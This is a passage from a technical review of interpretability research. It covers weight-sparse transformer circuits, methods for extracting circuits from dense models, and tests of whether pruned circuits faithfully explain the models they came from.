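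The models also have mildly sparse activations. Wherever a component reads, computes or writes, the model keeps only the largest quarter of the values and sets the rest to zero. Some activation sparsity makes the circuits smaller for a given loss, but too much makes them larger.

One part of the model is deliberately dense. It is a table with a row and a column for each of the 2,048 tokens in the vocabulary, and it gives a score to every possible next token based only on the current token. The table has about 4.2 million entries, but its meaning is obvious, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow each other.

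### Cutting the model down to one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of Python. In one, it must close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, it must continue a loop header with `in` if the loop began with `for`, or with a colon if it began with `while`.

For each task, the researchers look for the smallest circuit that can still perform it. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head's queries, keys or values, or one place where a component reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to one therefore forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

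The search gives every node a mask that is open or shut. A shut mask replaces the node's activation with its average over the training data, at every position and in every prompt. Training uses straight-through gradients to minimise the task loss plus a penalty on the number of open masks. The final circuit is the smallest that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86% ($e^{-0.15} \approx 0.86$).

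The pruned models are often poorly calibrated, so Gao and colleagues also fit a scale and a shift to the models' output scores. They say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. The search is sensitive to its settings, and they run it 256 times for each combination of model and task.

### Closing a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The opening quotation mark and the bracket before it form a single token, either `("` or `('`, and the model has to choose the closing token that matches.

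Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening quote. The quote detector is positive for both kinds of quote, while the type classifier is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query is nearly the same at every position.

Suppose the text so far is `print("hi there`, the detector and classifier are both 1 at the double quote and 0 elsewhere, and the constant query is 5:

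| | `print` | `("` | `hi` | `there` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key (quote detector) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score at the last position | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.007 | 0.98 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Value (type classifier) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The head's output is 0.98, which raises the score of `")` and lowers that of `')`. If the string had opened with a single quote, the value would be −1 and the output −0.98. The output's sign determines which of the two tokens the model favors. A longer string leaves less attention for the opening quote, which makes the prediction less confident but doesn't reverse it.

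Gao and colleagues checked two parts of this account on the whole range of training data. Holding the query constant increased the loss by about 18% as much as removing the head's output did, so variation in the query does help on some other text. Some of the nodes, but not all, had the same meaning throughout the data.

### Counting brackets, and fooling the model

In the bracket task, the model has to close a flat list with `]` and a nested list with `]]`. First, the embedding of `[` writes to three residual channels, which mark the token as an opening bracket. Then an attention head with nearly uniform attention averages this marker over all the tokens so far and writes the result to one channel as the list's depth. A second head turns the depth into a yes-or-no answer. It uses the depth as its query and has an attention sink, which is an extra term in the softmax denominator rather than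 a token. When the depth is low, the sink takes nearly all the attention. When the depth is high, the brackets' score exceeds the sink's, and the head's output favors `]]`.

An average is a poor substitute for a count. With an invented threshold of 0.15, the circuit would behave like this:

| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` |
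| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]` (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | `]]` (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the circuit and then produced them in the full, unpruned model. The model closed only one bracket on long nested lists, and it closed two on a flat list when a code comment contained unmatched brackets. These results support the explanation better than a low task loss does, because the inputs played no part in finding the circuit. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that these models average in a similar way.

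The bracket program that Huang and colleagues extracted avoids the first error because the start marker's share shrinks at the same rate as the brackets' share as the text gets longer.

### How much the diagrams leave out

Gao and colleagues interpreted a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the position of the `set()` or `""` that defines it. When the name appears again, a second head attends to the position that holds the copied name and copies the type from there. The model can then predict `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string.

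A circuit's nodes also have edges that the task doesn't need. The more there are, the harder it would be to find the circuit by following the weights, without already knowing the task:

| Circuit | Parts described | Edges between them and the rest of the model | Could someone trace it without task data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 1 query–key channel, 1 value channel | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | Gao and colleagues are optimistic |
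| Variable type | 4 query–key channels, 3 value channels | 100 | It may be difficult |
| Bracket counting | 6 channels | 283 | Probably not |

The published diagram of the bracket circuit is simplified to 7 nodes and 4 edges. It omits 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues also removed an attention layer that only amplified the depth signal, then rescaled the signal to compensate. They warn that careless rescaling of this kind can hide superposition.

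Each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day, and Gao and colleagues chose them because they looked simple. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were spread across several nodes that also do other things. The weights and pruned circuits are public, and Neuronpedia's *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* lets anyone browse the neurons of one model.

### Smaller circuits, weaker models

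Averaged over the tasks, a sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same training loss. Removing a circuit severely reduced performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Some of the 16-fold difference comes from how edges are counted. The search removes nodes, and every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes counts as an edge. If the search keeps five neurons and the eight channels they read from, a dense model has 40 edges between them, while a sparse model may have ten. The total number of nodes would be a useful second measure.

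For a model of fixed width, making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but raises the loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. Doubling the width doubles the number of neurons and quadruples the number of entries in each matrix. Each neuron then has half as many nonzero weights on average, which makes it easier to interpret, and there are more possible positions for the nonzero weights.

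More training data, by contrast, lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Small circuits don't always have simple nodes. Gao and colleagues replaced each node's activation with one of only two values, to test whether only "on" or "off" mattered. This often worked, but more so in models with more nonzero weights, which have larger circuits. The depth signal in the bracket circuit needs at least three values, for no list, a flat list and a nested list.

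The main drawback of sparse models is that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. On an H100 chip, the units that can handle scattered weights run at only about 6% of the speed of the units for dense blocks. Training also requires the gradients of all the zeroed weights to determine which ones should become nonzero again. Gao and colleagues believe that better software would help, but that sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones.

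### Bridges to a dense model

Because the sparse models require so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They train the sparse model next to the dense one and connect the two with bridges, one before each attention layer and each MLP. A bridge has an encoder, which turns the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse.

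Training has two objectives besides ordinary prediction. The translated activations should match the real ones, and hybrids of the two models should predict the same tokens as the dense model. A hybrid runs one model up to some layer, translates the activations through a bridge, and finishes in the other model. Each hybrid switches models only once, because if hybrids could switch at any layer, the number of possible routes would double with every added layer.

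To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues changed a channel in a four-layer sparse model and translated the change into the dense model. Suppose the channel for the type of quote is 1 after a double quote and −1 after a single one. To simulate a single quote, they would multiply the difference, −2, by the decoder's weights for that channel and add the result to the dense model's activations. In the experiment, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second edit, to a channel that marks lines ending in a colon, made the dense model more likely to put a colon after `return True`, though less strongly.

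These edits show that the dense model uses information along the directions found with the bridge. They don't show that the dense model computes this information the same way the sparse model does, or that the sparse circuit describes the dense model's later steps. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

### Labelling one weight at a time

A circuit explains what a weight does for one task, but the same weight may do other things elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, look for a description of when a weight matters on any text from the model's training distribution. They automate the search as follows:

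1. Set one MLP weight to zero and record how much the predictions change at every position in a large body of text.
2. Take the positions that account for 90% of the total change, with eight tokens on either side, and show them to a language model.
3. Ask it for 100 short Python functions that return true where the weight should matter.
4. Test each function by removing the weight everywhere except where the function is true, and then by removing it only where the function is true.

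Let $\text{CE}_0$ be the normal prediction loss, $\text{CE}_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $\text{CE}_f$ the loss when the weight is present only where function $f$ is true. The function's recovery is

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\text{CE}_\varnothing - \text{CE}_0} .$$

The inverse is the recovery for the opposite function, which is true wherever $f$ is false. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. If keeping the weight only where $f$ is true gives a loss of 2.3401, the recovery is 0.9. If keeping it only where $f$ is false gives a loss of 2.3408, the inverse is 0.2. The score is then 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75.

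The function must also be true at no more than half of the positions, because otherwise a function that is always true would get a perfect score. A function that is true at a random half of the positions scores only about 0.5.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested Gao and colleagues' Python model and a pair of models that Drori trained on simple stories, one sparse and one dense, for a critique of whether sparse circuits are faithful. A small dense language model, Pythia-70m, served as another comparison. The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed:

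| Model | Text used to write the function | One sample of new text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' model, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's model, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's model, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's sparse and dense models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. On the strictest test, the sparse model has about six times as many interpretable weights as the dense one.

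Published summaries give higher figures. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, another abstract of the study, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, based on a single sample of new text. The main paper's abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models, which matches none of the columns. The paper also counts zeros, which make up about 98–99% of a sparse model's parameters, when it concludes that the great majority of those parameters have explanations. At least 85% of the weights that have an effect lack a reliable description.

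The descriptions that pass can be informative. One weight in the Python model matters when the current token is `import` or `from`. A neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, and different weights matter for numbers with one, two or three digits. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron that looks like a detector for verbs of speech receives positive input for words such as "said" and "whispered", but negative input for "thought" and "believed". The neuron's activation alone wouldn't reveal these separate contributions.

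The method can find only what its functions can express. For one weight involved in closing strings, the best function that used only the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark can open or close a string. A function that also used up to eight earlier tokens scored 0.83. Weights that depend on longer context or on meaning may therefore fail the test even if their role is simple. The choice of language model also changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, though it did not change the order of the four models. A description that passes shows when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

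### Splitting dense weights into sparse ones

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a sparse model from scratch. They approximate a dense weight matrix $W$ of an existing model as the product of two sparse matrices:

$$W \approx AB .$$

This puts a row of new units between the matrix's inputs and outputs. Unit $i$ reads from the inputs with nonzero entries in column $i$ of $A$ and writes to the outputs with nonzero entries in row $i$ of $B$. A unit that reads three inputs and writes to four outputs has seven edges but contributes to twelve entries of the dense matrix. Researchers can rank the units, keep the most important ones for a task and replace each of the others with its average value.

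The product of factors with few nonzero entries can't match $W$ exactly. The method therefore runs text through the model and minimises the error on the activations it produces, instead of treating all inputs as equally likely. Fitting the factors without text keeps the product closer to $W$, but worsens the model's predictions more when the factors are very sparse.

Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix in GPT-2 with sparse units, and a few thousand tokens of text were enough to bring the loss close to the original model's. Transcoders, the learned MLP replacements that Draye and colleagues used, needed about a million tokens. At the same loss, the sparse units also gave circuits with fewer edges than transcoders did on all four tasks. The result was similar for one matrix in each of several Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters.

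Replacing a single matrix leaves the rest of the model dense. GPT-2 is the only model in which Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices. The errors added up, and the loss reached 3.90. Training the nonzero values further, with the zeros fixed in place, brought it down to 3.44. A model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, not counting GPT-2's original training, while training from scratch used 2.9 billion.

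The models in this comparison were much less sparse than those Gao and colleagues aim for. The converted model keeps 26.8 million nonzero weights, about 32% of the dense number, while Gao and colleagues' sparsest models keep 0.1%. In one analysis, GPT-2's 12 MLP output matrices produced 9,208 units, or about 767 per matrix. If such a matrix keeps half as many nonzero weights as the original, each unit has about 1,500 edges on average, too many to draw on a whiteboard.

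The units may still have recognisable meanings. Yan and colleagues inspected six highly ranked units from the "greater than" task about years, and four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. The researchers caution that units can interact and need not each represent a single concept.

### Small circuits in ordinary models

Dense models may not need conversion. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from the activations of individual MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the vector that an MLP writes to the residual stream, in which every entry mixes many neurons. They found that much of the apparent weakness of neurons as a basis for circuits came from earlier comparisons using that vector. Researchers often attribute this weakness to superposition and train extra networks to find better features.

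With a better ranking method as well, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the correct verb in phrases such as "the parents are". These neurons matched circuits built from learned features.

For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the search returned 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, turning the group up or down changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

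This weakens the case for learned features more than the case for weight-sparse training. Arora and colleagues didn't compare their circuits with those of a sparse model, and Gao and colleagues' dense baseline already used individual neurons. Arora and colleagues also needed about 100,000 edges to preserve over 80% of the verb preference, where an edge is the calculated influence of one neuron on another. Each of these neurons has thousands of input weights. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they suggest grouping and describing neurons automatically.

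### Prospects for larger models

Gao and colleagues hope to build a series of sparse models, up to about the ability of GPT-3, and to look for patterns that also occur in dense models. They don't expect to train a frontier model with sparse weights. Another option is to bridge a large model to a sparse one that covers only a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception or refusals.

Besides compute, interpretability is an obstacle to training larger sparse models. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still list this as a challenge a year later. Larger models also take more work to interpret. Explaining how a model makes three simple choices in Python took three days of a researcher's time, so a model with GPT-3's range of abilities would need automatic interpretation. So far, automatic labels cover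 at most 15% of a sparse model's nonzero weights.

For now, training from scratch makes most sense for a small model with a narrow task, when someone needs to trace individual decisions down to the weights. The methods for existing models work on much larger networks, but the resulting circuits are harder to read. Some of the field's effort is also moving elsewhere. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team, which long aimed to explain neural networks' mechanisms completely, now focuses more on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

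## Testing whether a small circuit is a true explanation

A short, readable circuit or program can still misdescribe the model it came from. Researchers first argued about this over attention weights. After BERT appeared in 2018, many visualised its attention, and Barez and colleagues recount that this led to a dispute over whether attention is enough to explain a model.

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks that use soft attention to classify texts and answer questions. A word's attention weight was often only weakly related to how much the prediction changed when they removed that word alone. They could also often find very different attention weights that gave almost the same prediction.

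Wiegreffe and Pinter objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text and left the rest of the network unchanged, so no trained model had produced those weights. They also copied the learned weights into a simpler network that looks at each word without its context. This network did better with the learned weights than with equal ones, so the learned weights carry information about which words matter. On some datasets, however, a model with fixed equal weights did about as well as the original, so learned attention could explain little of the original's performance there.

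Both sides' objections also apply to circuits. Several circuits may give the same output, and a search may construct a circuit that the model never uses. In this section, an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes of a circuit.

A simplified model can also match the original on familiar inputs but differ from it on others. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) tested this on nested brackets and code completion. The researchers trained transformers, then simplified their internal vectors by keeping a few main directions or grouping similar vectors. The simplified versions matched the originals more closely on inputs like the training data than on new kinds of input, such as unfamiliar bracket structures. They sometimes failed on new inputs that the originals handled well, but sometimes did better than the originals. One possible cause is that simplification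 drops directions along which the vectors vary little in training, even though those directions matter a great deal for deeper nesting.

### Four tests of pruned circuits

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) looked for similar problems in the kind of circuits that Gao and colleagues extract by pruning weight-sparse models. Drori trained one dense and three sparse two-layer models on simple stories and pruned them for three tasks. The first task was to choose "he" or "she" after a text such as "when leo ran to the beach,". The second was to choose "him" or "her" after a text such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", where the pronoun refers to the first name. The third was to choose between a full stop and a question mark.

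The original result mostly held. At the same loss, the sparse models' circuits had fewer nodes than the dense model's on both pronoun tasks. On punctuation, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the gap was narrower. The circuits also looked interpretable, but four further tests gave reasons to doubt that they show what the models compute.

Drori first tested a nonsense task, searching for a circuit that continues "when leo went to the woods," with "is" if the name is male and "when" if it is female. A circuit of about 30 nodes gave the specified word a probability of about 95%. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Stories don't continue this way, so the search must have created most of the behaviour by choosing which nodes to remove. Drori cites earlier work on images in which similar searches found well-performing subnetworks even in models with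 random weights.

Drori then examined attention in a circuit for choosing "he" or "she", which used a single attention head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contained none of the head's query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the search had kept only value nodes that respond strongly to names and very weakly to everything else, so averaging over all the tokens passed on little except the name. Someone reading this circuit would miss that the full model uses the head's attention to pick out the name.

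Pruning also changed the roles of individual nodes. In one circuit, a node seemed to carry the gender of the first name to the last token, but in the full model its value there didn't depend on the first name. Another node distinguished questions from other sentences only after pruning. Labels based on these nodes' activations in the circuit would be wrong for the full model.

The last test used new inputs. For the "him" or "her" task, Drori had searched with prompts in which the two people had opposite genders. Two rules fit such prompts equally well, but they disagree when the genders are the same:

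| Prompt | Use the first name's gender | Use the opposite of the second name's gender |
|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him | him |
| when leo went to the shop, alex urged | him | her |

The full model was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender ones, so it mostly follows the first rule. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting values and data orders, and 77 runs reached an acceptable loss. Many of the resulting circuits followed the second rule instead, giving the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts.

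Layer normalisation may explain part of this. Suppose ten nodes each write 0.5 in the direction of the right answer, and the residual stream has size 10. After division by the size, the signal is 5/10 = 0.5. If pruning leaves one of the ten nodes and shrinks the stream to size 1, the signal is 0.5/1 = 0.5, so one node gives the same signal as ten. When Drori made the pruned model use the full model's divisors, the circuits became much larger at the same loss. These circuits also handled same-gender prompts better in the model used for the last test, but worse in a smaller model.

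### How far the criticism reaches

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed but does not reject sparse training. Drori's version of the method sets removed nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits in Drori's tests, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. One reply to the post, apparently from the original team, called the comparison of nodes before and after pruning very convincing, but reported that averages had generally given smaller circuits in the team's own experiments. Drori now thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for the choice between "he" and "she".

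The four tests therefore don't show that the published circuits are wrong. The bracket circuit has independent support, because it predicted two errors that the full model then made. But averages don't remove the underlying problem. Another commenter, who works on splitting networks into simpler parameter components, explained that a large network contains many important nodes whose effects cancel, so a search can produce almost any output with very few nodes by choosing which of the cancelling nodes to remove.

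A third commenter argued in defence that someone who searches through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will eventually find a usable screw, but this doesn't prove that a screw's shape reveals nothing about its purpose. That is a fair point about reading a circuit once it exists, but it doesn't help establish whether the full model uses that circuit.

Even a circuit that the model uses may not be the only one that can do the task, so a diagram of it may leave out another. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a model's circuits non-unique if two different circuits both keep task accuracy within a set tolerance, and strongly non-unique if the two also share few edges.

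### Vision models with fewer edges but no fewer nodes

In *Sparse but not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether sparsity makes an image classifier easier to interpret. The classifier is a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens. Zhang removed up to 90% of its weights, then trained it further to recover accuracy. With 70% of the weights removed, it classified 80.4% of images correctly, compared with 83.7% before any were removed.

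The first version of the study, from March 2026, found that circuits for recognising one category had about 2.5 times fewer edges at 70% sparsity but used 41.6% of the nodes instead of 29.0%. Individual neurons didn't respond more selectively to one category, and neither did the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a vector as a list of features with only a few active.

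A revised version uses a stricter search and reports about 3 times fewer circuit weights than in the dense model at 70% sparsity and 9 times fewer at 90%. Most of this reduction occurs because pruning leaves fewer weights in total. A circuit holds 22.8% of the weights in the dense model and about 24% of the remaining weights in a pruned model. At 70% sparsity, 30% of the weights remain, so the circuit holds about 7% of the original number. The pruned models' circuits still have slightly more nodes than the dense model's, by less than one percentage point.

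Zhang also tested attribution maps, which are meant to mark the pixels that matter most to a prediction. One measure reveals the pixels in order of importance and records how quickly the model's confidence rises. The dense model scored 0.599, the 70%-sparse model scored 0.662, and a dense model with the same extra training as the sparse one but no pruning scored 0.708. The extra training had made the models more confident. Divided by confidence, the three scores were 0.770, 0.766 and 0.790, so pruning brought no improvement.

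These results don't contradict those of Gao and colleagues, who make their models sparse during training rather than afterwards.

### Transcoders that skip a step

Transcoders, the learned replacements for MLPs that Draye and colleagues used to trace features, can be unfaithful in another way. A study listed at ICML in 2026, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrates this on a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The network has four true-or-false inputs and computes

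$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first layer works out the parts of each XOR, and the second layer combines them.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's outputs perfectly, but its second-layer features were never active. Four first-layer features each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and produced the answer directly. The resulting circuit has several one-step links from the inputs to the answer, but removing the network's single second-layer neuron leaves it unable to compute the answer.

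The training penalty favours this shortcut because an active feature can write to later layers with little added penalty, while a new feature in a later layer adds much more. In preliminary evidence from real language models, cross-layer transcoders and transcoders trained for one layer at a time sometimes gave sharply different accounts of the same behaviour. Draye and colleagues' attribution graphs could therefore also leave out intermediate steps.

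A transcoder for a single layer can also reproduce the layer's outputs without computing them the same way. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. When one list made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature that recognised that whole list, although the layer treats every number separately. Penalising the transcoder when its outputs responded differently from the layer's to small changes in the input removed the feature. Olah presents this as an early result on a toy problem.

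Like Tracr's compiled models, the model in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) lets researchers check interpretability tools against a known answer. They can score transcoders and sparse autoencoders against the model's true key and value vectors.

### A test sequence for reviewers

No single test can establish that a circuit is faithful, but each can rule out a particular mistake:

| Test | What the reviewer does | What a failure shows |
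|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Keeps the circuit and ablates everything else | The circuit lacks something the behaviour needs |
| Necessity | Ablates the circuit and keeps everything else | The model has another route to the answer |
| Choice of ablation | Repeats the sufficiency test with other replacement values | The circuit works only with particular artificial values |
| Causal scrubbing | Swaps activations that the explanation treats as equivalent | A node carries something the explanation leaves out |
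| New inputs | Compares circuit and model where rival rules disagree | The circuit follows a different rule |
| Controls | Repeats the search or measurement where it should fail | The method would have reported success anyway |
| Prediction | Uses the circuit to predict new errors in the full model | The explanation is wrong or incomplete |

To test sufficiency, the reviewer should compare the circuit's outputs with the model's outputs instead of the correct answers, because a circuit that is more accurate than its model isn't describing it. In one of Zhang's heavily pruned models, circuits trained on the correct labels separated their category from others with 90.4% accuracy, while the model itself reached 82.6%. The reviewer should also look at the raw score. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a circuit for refusing requests that shifted towards compliance when the researchers isolated it from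 the rest of the model, a reversal that a score with a minimum of zero would have hidden.

Necessity tests work best on groups of nodes. According to *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), most cross-layer transcoder features have no effect when removed one at a time, because other features compensate. In Gemma-2-2B, only about 185 features per circuit search had any effect. A feature may therefore be relevant even if removing it alone has no effect.

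### How mean ablation can pass a wrong circuit

Suppose a model chooses between "she" and "he" by adding the values of three nodes, and a positive total means "she". Node X is 1 for a female name and −1 for a male name. Node Y takes X as input and outputs −X, so the two always cancel. Node Z is 2 for a female name and −2 for a male name, so it alone determines the answer. All three nodes average zero over equal numbers of female and male names.

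Someone now claims that the circuit is X:

| Experiment | Female name | Male name |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1 − 1 + 2 = 2 | −1 + 1 − 2 = −2 |
| Keep X, set Y and Z to their averages | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | −1 + 0 + 0 = −1 |
| Set X to its average, let Y respond | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Keep X and Y, set Z to its average | 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 | −1 + 1 + 0 = 0 |
| Keep X, take Y and Z from a text with the other gender | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | −1 − 1 + 2 = 0 |

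In the second row, X passes the sufficiency test with perfect accuracy because the averages remove Y, which would otherwise cancel X. The other experiments show that X is not the true circuit. X isn't necessary in the third row, and it gives no answer in the fourth and fifth. The true circuit, Z, passes all the corresponding tests, including the last one, because X and Y cancel regardless of which text they come from.

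The fourth row is a simple case of the remedy that the commenter on parameter components proposed. After the researcher chooses which nodes to keep, an optimiser searches the others for the set whose ablation does the most damage. A faithful circuit should keep working whichever of them are ablated, since the nodes outside it supposedly don't matter. Without limits, the optimiser could also break a good circuit by exploiting random noise, so the commenter's group makes it use the same choice for a whole batch of inputs.

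The layer-norm divisor needs a similar check. When Zhang fixed it at the full model's value, label-trained circuits in the dense model lost 22.6 points of accuracy. Using exactly that value during the search made training unstable, so Zhang divides by the larger of the full model's value and the circuit's own, which prevents a small circuit from amplifying its signal. Without this rule, the pruned vision models no longer had larger circuits than the dense one, though the differences were within the margin of error.

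A method that scores well under one kind of ablation may not work well for another use. *CircuitKIT* compared ten ways of ranking components by importance in a three-billion-parameter Llama model. Methods with higher faithfulness scores tended to preserve less accuracy when used to prune the model (rank correlation −0.78).

### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far check which nodes matter, but not whether a person's description of what they compute is correct. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed causal scrubbing in 2022 to test the description as well. The researcher states what each node computes, which implies that certain inputs are interchangeable at that node. The test swaps in activations from such inputs throughout the network and checks whether the network still shows the behaviour. Nodes that supposedly don't matter can take their activations from any input.

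For example, suppose the claim is that one value channel in the circuit for closing Python strings carries only the type of the opening quotation mark. To test this, a researcher replaces the channel's activation in `print("hi there` with its activation in another text where the string opens with a double quote. The model should still close the string with a double quote. If the model's predictions get much worse, the channel also carries something else, such as information about the bracket or the length of the string.

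Causal scrubbing can detect such omissions, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that treat the same inputs as interchangeable. Errors can also cancel out, as in the example with X and Y. Drori thinks the approach is on the right track but may be too strict. Most descriptions of nodes are approximate, and small inaccuracies in many nodes can add up to a large loss even if the overall account is sound.

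### New inputs, controls and predictions

Tests on new inputs are most useful when they separate features that always occur together in the original task, such as the opposite genders in Drori's prompts. A reviewer can list the simplest alternative rules and write a few inputs for which those rules predict different outputs.

As a control, Zhang searched for circuits that assign images of an unrelated category to the target category, a rule the model doesn't follow. These circuits reached 92.9% accuracy on new images with 19% of the dense model's nodes. In a second control, Zhang assigned the labels at random, and accuracy on new images stayed near chance, at 52.5%. The search can therefore invent a consistent rule, but it can't make memorised labels generalise to new images. A reviewer who sees only the second control might wrongly conclude that the search can't invent rules.

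Other controls test whether the selected parts are special. A reviewer can compare them with random nodes of the same number and kind, or with deleting the part, as in the tests of Python functions for attention heads. The order of the training data also needs checking. When Zhang put all the images of the target category first in the search, the 90%-sparse model's circuits were 6.1 percentage points larger than the dense model's. With shuffled images, the difference was 1.5 points. Two searches with the same order found circuits of similar size, but only 65% of the nodes found by either search were found by both, so claims about size were more reliable than claims about particular nodes.

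The most convincing evidence is a correct prediction about the full model, because the search had no chance to fit that prediction. The bracket errors are one example, and Zhang's study contains another. Removing 70% of the weights without further training lowered accuracy on many categories. If a circuit contains the weights a category depends on, restoring them should repair that category. Restoring weights in the category's own circuit undid 94% of the damage, while restoring equally many weights of similar importance elsewhere undid 8%. This supports the claim that the circuits locate important weights, but not any particular account of what those weights compute. For extracted code, a solver can look for inputs that should cause errors, and the reviewer can then run them through the original model.

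### Tests with human readers

None of these tests measures whether people understand an explanation. Drori judged how interpretable the circuits looked by reading them. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, whose work Zhang cites, tested how well people understand single units in vision models. They showed participants images that strongly activate a unit and asked which of two new images would also activate it. Units in larger models were no easier to interpret.

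To test whether a circuit diagram helps people predict the full model's answers, researchers need a control group that sees only examples of those answers. The test should also include inputs on which the model fails. If the diagram helps only on familiar inputs, people may have understood the circuit but not the model. An unfaithful diagram could make people's predictions worse, so the test should record how confident they were in their predictions.
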